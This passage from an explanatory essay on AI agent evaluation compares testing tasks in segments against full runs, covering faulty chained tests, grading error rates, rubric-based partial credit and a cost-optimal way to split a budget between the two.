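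The choice of what to show helped reveal the correct operation, even though the evaluator never labelled it. Hiding tables also shortened the text, so Nie and colleagues don't attribute the whole improvement to the hint. Hiding tables helped a stronger model much less. An untrained 27-billion-parameter model rose from 16 completions to 20. Checkpoints that contain only the relevant files can therefore make a weak agent look almost as good as a strong one.

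Peng and colleagues recommend testing the agent both with the segment's goal stated and with only the overall goal stated. For the third repair, the agent would be told to fix a named bug in one group of runs. In another, it would get all four original bug reports and a program with the first two bugs already fixed, and would have to work out what remained.

Suppose the agent passes each repair 80% of the time when told which bug to fix and 60% of the time when not told. The predicted success rates for the whole task are then 41% and 13%. If full runs succeed 10% of the time, the residual falls from 1.41 to 0.26, so most of the apparent damage from a long run was due to the difficulty of finding out what to do next.

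### When combining segments breaks the test

A chain's test can be faulty even if the test for every segment is sound. Wan and colleagues had checked the test for every subtask in their chains and confirmed that a model could solve each subtask. Yet on 18 of the 226 chains, all 19 models failed all five attempts (1,710 runs in total).

In all 18 chains, the instruction had been shortened to a single final goal, but the test still checked for intermediate steps that the instruction didn't mention. The reference solution for each chain passed when the researchers replayed it, but they had built it by joining the subtask solutions, so it included the unstated steps. Nobody had required a model to solve an assembled chain from its instruction alone.

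Wan and colleagues leave open whether the missing requirements caused the failures or the chains were too hard. Seventeen of the 18 chains belong to the two simulated services, out of 13, whose tests check intermediate steps most strictly. Looking for chains that no model passes also misses chains that models almost always fail, such as one with the same pattern that one run in 95 passed.

An evaluator who drops such chains after seeing the results may be removing tasks that are merely difficult. Leaving out the 18 raises the average success rate on chains from 77.0% to 83.7%. It is safest to set the exclusion rule in advance and report results with and without the excluded chains, as Wan and colleagues do. Better still, someone who hasn't seen the segments should attempt the combined task and compare its instruction with its test before any scored run. Cuadron and Gupta did something similar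 for single requests. Two models attempted each request without seeing its tests, and models from three families then had to agree that the request's wording matched the tests.

Combined tests can also be too lenient. In *FeatureArc* (2026), agents built software features in several stages. Of the 273 runs that passed the test for the last stage, 69 failed the test for the whole chain. An evaluator who checked only the last stage would have wrongly counted about a quarter of those runs as successes.

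Grading errors can be larger than the effect the evaluator is trying to measure. In the audit that Peng and colleagues cite, the reviewing agent disagreed with 1.4% of the verdicts from purpose-written tests and 32.4% of those from inherited ones. Suppose that in every disagreement, the test had rejected correct work. If each of four segments has its own test and the full run has only one, the prediction includes four chances of a wrong rejection, compared with one in the full-run result. The three extra chances lower the residual by 0.04 at the 1.4% rate and by 1.17 at the 32.4% rate.

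The residual for Jin and colleagues' bug chains was 0.16 over all models. Tests with the lower error rate would shift a residual of that size by about a quarter, and tests with the higher rate could reverse its sign. These are worst cases because the reviewing agent can also be mistaken and because wrongly accepted work shifts the residual the other way. Using the same four tests in the full runs removes most of this bias if the tests make the same mistakes there.

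### Partial credit in full runs

When almost no full run succeeds, an evaluator can still learn from scoring how far each run got. *Odysseys* (Jang, Koh and colleagues, 2026) does this for 200 tasks on live websites, such as planning a trip across several booking sites. It splits each task's requirements into a rubric of 3 to 12 items, for a total of 1,225 across all tasks. After a run, a language model uses the screenshots and the agent's actions to judge each item separately.

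Claude Opus 4.6 satisfied 68.9% of the items in an average task and every item in 44.5% of tasks. On the hardest tasks, it satisfied every item 11.0% of the time but scored 53.2% with partial credit. The researchers could also see different kinds of failure in tasks that would score zero without partial credit. Opus often kept gathering information until it ran out of steps and never wrote the document the user had asked for, while GPT-5.4 sometimes wrote a detailed plan and stopped.

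Dividing the grading with a rubric made it more accurate, even though the run itself was not divided. On 120 runs that people also graded, the judge agreed with them about whether the task was complete 92.6% of the time when it used the rubric, compared with 75.2% when it gave a single overall verdict. The rubric's disagreement rate of about 7% is still well above that of purpose-written software tests.

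The item scores can't replace segment success rates, because an agent may fail an item only by never reaching it. Agents planning visits to 30 baseball stadiums got stuck collecting schedules, so their zeros for flights and hotels are no evidence that they can't book them. An agent can also earn a high partial score and still fail every task. On the largest finance tasks that Liu and colleagues tested, GPT-5.6 Sol met 85.8% of the goals on average but completed none of the tasks.

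Partial credit works best alongside segment tests. If the evaluator applies each segment's test at the matching boundary of the full run, the scores show where full runs fall behind the prediction. The agent shouldn't see those results, because telling it that a repair has failed changes the run. With Opus 4.6, a 100-step run on these web tasks costs about $2.50 and takes about 30 minutes, so an evaluator could afford many. The choice between segments and full runs is harder when each full run costs $50 or more.

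### Dividing a fixed budget

An evaluator with limited money can test many tasks in segments, run a random sample of the same tasks in full, and use the sample to correct the estimate. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, developed the method for combining cheap and expensive ratings of a model's answers. Applied to segments, the estimate is

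(average segment score over all tasks) + (average of full-run score minus segment score over the sampled tasks).

The second term removes the systematic error, however poor the segment scores are. Poor scores only make the estimate less precise. The best share of tasks to run in full is

p = √[(cₛ/c_f) × D/(V − D)],

where cₛ is the cost of testing one task in segments, c_f is the cost of a full run, V is the variance of the full-run scores, and D is the average squared difference between the two scores.

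Suppose the budget is $9,000, a full run costs $50, and a task's four segments cost $10 in total. A task gets a segment score of 1 if the agent passes all four segments, and a full-run score of 1 if the full run succeeds. If 30% of full runs succeed, V is 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21. If the two scores disagree on 5% of tasks, D is 0.05. The best share of tasks to run in full is then √(0.2 × 0.05/0.16), or 25%. The evaluator tests 400 tasks in segments for $4,000 and runs 100 of them in full for $5,000.

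Suppose the agent passes every segment on 33% of the 400 tasks. Among the 100 tasks with full runs, it passes every segment but fails the full run on four, and fails at least one segment but passes the full run on one. The net difference is three tasks in 100, so the estimate drops by 3 percentage points to 30%.

| How the evaluator spends $9,000 | Tasks tested in segments | Full runs | Systematic error | Standard error |
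|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segments only | 900 | 0 | 3 points too high | 1.6 points |
| Full runs only | 0 | 180 | None | 3.4 points |
| Both | 400 | 100 | None | 3.0 points |

The improvement over full runs alone is modest. Reaching a standard error of 3.0 points with only full runs would cost about $11,700. The 3-point gap, estimated from the 100 paired results, has a standard error of 2.2 points. Those results are enough to correct the estimate, but not to establish that full runs do worse than the segments predict.

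The example assumes that the tasks are an independent random sample of the work the evaluator cares about, that every task costs the same, and that the evaluator picks the 100 at random. It also assumes that V and D are known, though in practice a pilot study would have to estimate them. The result is sensitive to D. If the scores disagree on more than about 9% of tasks, the evaluator would do better at these prices to spend the whole budget on full runs.

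Many agents would exceed that limit by chance alone. GPT-5's results varied from run to run on about a third of METR's two-hour tasks. If it passes that third half the time, even two full runs would disagree on 17% of the two-hour tasks. The method suits agents that nearly always pass a task or nearly always fail it, like the strongest models that Wan and colleagues tested.

Angelopoulos and colleagues also show how to concentrate full runs where the segment-based score is most likely to be wrong, for instance on tasks whose later segments depend heavily on earlier ones. The evaluator then weights each full run to correct for its chance of selection. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) extends this kind of method to several measures with different costs, so an evaluator could combine canonical checkpoints, checkpoints from the agent's own runs, and full runs. However, every task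 must have some chance of a full run, so the correction can't cover tasks that are too long or dangerous to run from start to finish.
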